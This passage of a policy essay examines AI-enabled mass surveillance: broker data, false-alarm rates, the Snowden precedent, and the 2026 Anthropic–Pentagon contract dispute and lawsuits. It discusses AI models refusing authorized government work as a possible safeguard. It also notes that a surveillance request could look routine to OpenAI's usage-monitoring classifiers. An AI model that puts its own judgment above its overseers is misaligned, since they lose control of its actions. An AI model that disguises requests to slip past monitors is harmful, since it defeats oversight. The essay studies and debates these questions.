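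One purchased dataset may reveal little by itself. Location records may carry a device number but no name, and browsing records may come from another broker in a different format. Agencies could combine such data before language models, usually by matching an identifier the datasets shared, such as a phone number. They also did not need AI to identify people from their movements. An older study cited by Lermen and colleagues found that four points in time and place were enough to single out 95% of people in a phone dataset.

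Language models can also use clues that do not fit into a database column. They might connect a complaint about a long commute, a post about a sick parent and a device that spends every night at one address. An analyst can also start with a trait and ask for everyone who seems to have it. Faiza Patel's examples include people likely to attend a protest against immigration enforcement and people likely to organize an anti-abortion rally.

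Few rules restrict how intelligence agencies buy and use commercial data. A 2024 policy framework calls for extra care with "sensitive" purchased data, but each agency decides which of its datasets qualify. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. In June 2026 a coalition that included the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked Congress to close this loophole and the one for US-person queries, citing AI as the reason for urgency.

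### False alarms when targets are rare

Critics often argue that mass screening cannot work because the people the government is looking for are so rare. Suppose there are 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, and a system detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 2,970 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of those flagged would be terrorists.

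This seriously weakens the security case. If investigators needed one day to clear each person, the false alarms would take about 1,200 years of working time. The assumed accuracy is also generous. SKYNET missed half its targets, and nobody can properly measure the accuracy of a system that predicts attacks, because a flagged person who never attacks anyone may have been wrongly flagged or may have changed their mind.

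Screening would still have some use, because a flagged person in this example is about a thousand times more likely to be a terrorist than a person chosen at random. A second test that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people would cut the 300,000 to 3,000, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But the mistakes often won't be independent. A journalist who travels like a courier may also call militants and read their websites, and so look suspicious on every test.

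Lermen and colleagues report a result that seems to answer the objection, but their sample was too small to support it. They calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would find about 9% of the matches, and 90% of its answers would be correct. To be that accurate, the method could give a false match for only about one in a million accounts without a match. They tested about 5,000 such accounts, and a sample of that size cannot distinguish an error rate of one in a million from one in 10,000. At the higher rate, only about 8% of the answers would be correct.

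A system's poor accuracy adds to the danger for the people it flags. Faiza Patel notes that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a warning more than for acting on a false one. The people flagged could have an immigration application refused, be put on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge, or be visited by the police. A program that is bad at catching terrorists could still harm hundreds of thousands of people in these ways.

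The objection also fails when the targets are common, so a system that performs badly against terrorists would work well against a political movement. If a government used a system as accurate as the one above to find the 3 million people who attended a protest, it would correctly flag 2.97 million of them and wrongly flag about 297,000 other people. About 91% of those flagged would be protesters.

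## The argument from precedent and the 2026 Pentagon dispute

Writers who cite Snowden in debates about AI mostly make some version of the same argument:

1. A democracy built a system of mass surveillance in secret.
2. It did so by stretching existing law.
3. The oversight that followed was only partial.
4. AI removes a practical limit that remained, the shortage of people to examine the data.

They conclude that a government's promise to use AI lawfully is not enough protection when the same government also decides, in secret, what the law means. This conclusion is not a prediction that any particular democracy will turn AI on its whole population.

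Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument bluntly on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He recalls how the NSA relied on the word "relevant" to collect phone records in bulk. The Pentagon now says it would never use AI for mass surveillance because that is already illegal, and he thinks it would be "extremely naive" to take this at face value. He argues that no government will call its own program "mass surveillance". He exaggerates when he says the NSA collected "literally every phone record in America", but his point holds if it collected most of them.

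The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) make a more detailed version of this argument in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic. They add two precedents from the years after September 11: the NSA's warrantless wiretapping and the CIA's torture program. Justice Department lawyers secretly approved both, and the public saw their reasoning only years later.

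The lawyers also find that current policy stretches the meanings of words. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe they need it for their work, and it counts anything the public can buy as publicly available. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, has dismissed *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's ruling on phone location records, as a "narrow" decision that does not cover data purchases. Unlike the NSA's reading of "relevant," these readings are public, so people can argue about them.

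Other legal interpretations are still secret. In spring 2026 Senator Wyden warned about a classified interpretation concerning Section 702, separate from the FISA court's March ruling on filters. In Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), Goitein said Wyden's earlier warnings of this kind had been right, and pointed to Snowden's leaks. That record is a good reason to take the new warning seriously, though nobody without a clearance can check it.

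The privacy lawyer Cindy Cohn and Bruce Schneier are more concerned with how surveillance spreads. In *25 Years of Mass Surveillance is Enough* (2026), they argue that the government built its legal and technical machinery to fight terrorism, and that it has since grown far beyond that purpose. They write that police forces now use mass surveillance routinely and that immigration agents use it too. If they are right, an AI system that is defensible for its first purpose may later be used for others.

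### Amodei's case for new law

Dario Amodei bases his argument on what the law openly allows rather than on Snowden. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), he says the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. In a January essay that the ACLU and CDT quote, he warned that a government could generate "a complete list of anyone who disagrees" with it.

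So on Amodei's account, the Pentagon could carry out mass surveillance even if it read every statute exactly as the public does. The two arguments also call for different remedies. Publishing secret legal opinions would help guard against another secret reinterpretation of a word like "relevant", but would not stop purchases that are already legal. A new statute could forbid those purchases, but the precedent gives some reason to worry about how government lawyers would read it.

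### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon since 2024 as a subcontractor to Palantir, a data analytics firm, according to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

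According to The Washington Times (2026), Hegseth said that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal. If so, Anthropic's restriction prohibited nothing legal, which raises the question of why Hegseth fought it. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) infers that he and President Trump want to be able to use AI for mass surveillance. Hegseth's refusal to accept the restriction isn't enough to show this, because a military might reject any supplier's veto on principle.

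Reports of the negotiations are better evidence. According to a New York Times report quoted in Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026), the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing, while Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA. The Decoder adds that Anthropic wanted a legally binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans would be off-limits, and that the Pentagon refused.

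Anthropic was reportedly ready to let AI analyze material that probably includes the Section 702 database, which contains the messages of Americans who write to foreign targets. Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, objects that an agent could then prompt the AI instead of running the logged query that the rules now require. It wants Congress to count every American message that a model takes in as a query, for both reporting and warrant requirements. Even the ACLU and CDT, which wrote in support of Anthropic, said that the report raised important questions about where the company had set its limits.

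There is a reasonable case for drawing the line between FISA material and purchased data. FISA material is subject to a court, deletion rules and audits, while purchased data has very few safeguards. But that distinction depends on the same oversight that missed the FBI's filter. The NSA was also already an Anthropic customer. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access to one of Anthropic's models, though this does not establish that they had used it on intercepted messages.

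### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, she found that the Pentagon had retaliated for Anthropic's public criticism rather than acted on a credible threat.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, on 25 September in the case about the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

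On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

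Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, so a final win for Anthropic would not settle whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze purchased data on Americans.

### The wording of OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. The contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes" (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). OpenAI said the contract would not enable mass surveillance of Americans, citing its technical safeguards, the contract's wording and existing law. If the argument from precedent is right, existing law is the weakest of these three protections. According to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), the contract's original wording also protected only "private information", which left out data bought from brokers.

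After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their agreement on 2 March. The clause, which SiliconANGLE quotes, bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It rules out "deliberate" tracking or monitoring and expressly covers commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

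On paper, this gave OpenAI much of what Anthropic had reportedly asked for. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The ACLU and CDT describe agencies acquiring huge datasets that mix foreigners' and Americans' data, saying they want the foreigners' data, and then keeping and searching the Americans' data as well. A Pentagon office that bought worldwide phone location data could also say that it wanted only the foreigners' data.

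A court might well reject that reading, since the clause explicitly mentions purchased data. But the question seems unlikely to reach a court, because the Americans in the dataset are not parties to the contract and would probably never learn about the search.

OpenAI has one safeguard that the phone companies lacked. It runs the models on its own cloud-based system, with automated classifiers that it says let it independently verify that the Pentagon stays within the limits. How well this works will depend on what data the classifiers receive. A request to summarize one device's movements may look the same whether the device belongs to a foreign officer or a protester in Ohio.

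Just Security reported that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. The Pentagon lost one supplier when Anthropic refused, but it found others within months.

### Approval and good faith

Defenders of the NSA can object that the phone program was not a rogue operation. The executive branch ran it, the FISA court kept approving it, and Congress renewed Section 215 during the collection. The privacy board also saw no sign of harassment or blackmail.

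These facts weaken comparisons with a police state, but they make the precedent more relevant to a promise to act lawfully. Officials asked for permission and got it, from judges who heard only the government's side and from a Congress that debated the law without telling voters what it was renewing. Stricter enforcement might have been enough if the NSA had simply broken the law.

The board's finding is mainly evidence about the people who ran that program. It is weaker evidence of what later officials would do with similar data, and FBI agents did later search Section 702 data for protesters and political donors without good reason.

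### The leaker as a safeguard

Another reply is that the system corrected itself. Newspapers published the documents, and two years later Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records. Both would have been much less likely in an autocracy.

But the correction began more than eleven years after President Bush authorized the program, and only because a contractor gave classified files to journalists. Elected critics had been unable to bring it about. Baratta (2026) notes that Senator Russ Feingold, an early opponent of the Patriot Act, was not vindicated until Snowden's disclosures, after he had lost his seat. Wyden knew Clapper's answer to him was false but could not publicly explain why.

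AI could weaken this safeguard. A program that needs thousands of analysts gives each of them a chance to object, but one that runs on models might need only a few dozen people. Dwarkesh Patel recalls the East German border guards who would not shoot in 1989, and worries that a government with perfectly obedient AI workers would never face such a refusal.

The effect on leaks is less certain than the effect on refusals. Snowden worked on the NSA's computer systems, and an AI surveillance program would still need people to maintain its systems, at least until models do that too. It would also involve engineers at outside companies. In 2026, Anthropic announced its refusal, so the public learned about the disagreement without a leak of classified documents.

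Dwarkesh Patel would like AI systems to have a moral sense so that they might refuse, as the guards did. He concedes that what one person calls virtue another will call misalignment, meaning a failure to do what the system's controllers want. In its ruling, the D.C. Circuit accepted the fear that Claude might be made to decline authorized work as a reason to exclude it, so a supplier can lose the Pentagon's business because its model might refuse.

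Routine disclosure would be a more dependable safeguard than a leaker. A list of questions for Congress in Just Security includes whether the FISA court has a full description of every AI system in the Section 702 program, and what officials can publish about any Pentagon surveillance of Americans so that the Section 215 episode does not recur.

### China and the charge of hypocrisy

Chinese state media have cited PRISM since 2013 to answer American complaints about Chinese hacking and surveillance. They have a point about capability, since both governments can intercept messages on a vast scale and can now use AI to read them.

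This does not make the two systems equivalent. After 2013, American newspapers printed the secrets, customers sued, and Congress changed the law. Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the Pentagon, took the government to court, and won one of its two cases. No Chinese company could expect to challenge the Ministry of State Security in this way. The governments have also used their data differently. In Xinjiang, police used a surveillance database to pick out Uyghurs for detention, and the Snowden documents do not show the NSA doing anything comparable to Americans.

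These differences all come from courts, elections and a free press rather than the technology. They protect Americans only to the extent that those institutions can find out what the agencies are doing.

### How much one case can prove

The Snowden disclosures prove that a democracy can conduct bulk surveillance, but one episode is weak evidence of how often democracies will. Britain's own bulk program and warrantless spying by American agencies before 1978 add some evidence, but the known cases are a skewed sample. Programs that stay within the law rarely cause a scandal, and programs that stay secret are never counted, so nobody can calculate a rate.

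Some decisions require only evidence that such surveillance is possible. Someone drafting a contract and wondering whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit needs to know only that this limit has failed before, on a large scale, and that outsiders could not tell. A forecast that the United States will use AI to surveil its whole population needs evidence about present intentions, and the Pentagon's reported refusal to rule out using commercial data on Americans is more informative about those than anything from 2013.

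### Who should set the limits

The technology analyst Ben Thompson compares AI to nuclear weapons. If a private company had developed them and tried to dictate terms to the military, he wrote, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". Dwarkesh Patel, who quotes him, accepts part of this. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet during any war Musk judged unauthorized, and says no defense secretary could accept such a term. He thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have declined to buy from Anthropic but should not have tried to damage the company's other business.

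He rejects the nuclear comparison for two reasons. First, a bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialization, which governments dealt with by banning particular weapons and uses without commandeering every factory. Second, the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors, and later did.

Thompson's comparison is about power, but a democratic argument supports the same side, since voters elect Congress and the President but not Anthropic. Most of the Pentagon's critics agree. EFF says that limits on surveillance are properly a matter for Congress and the courts, and it quotes Amodei saying "I actually do believe it is Congress's job". In a letter to congressional committees, reported in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), campaign groups likewise wrote that Americans should not have to depend on a private company as the "last line of defense" for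 their rights.

People still disagree about what a company may do while Congress has not acted. A refusal to sell is much weaker than a veto, because the government can still pass a law, build its own system or buy from another company. The power to refuse may also be temporary. Dwarkesh Patel expects that by 2028 anyone will be able to download a model good enough to take notes on a camera feed, and the government would then need no company's consent. He wants laws against specific uses, including an AI-powered surveillance state, but opposes broad regulation of AI because he thinks officials would use it to put more pressure on companies that refuse them.
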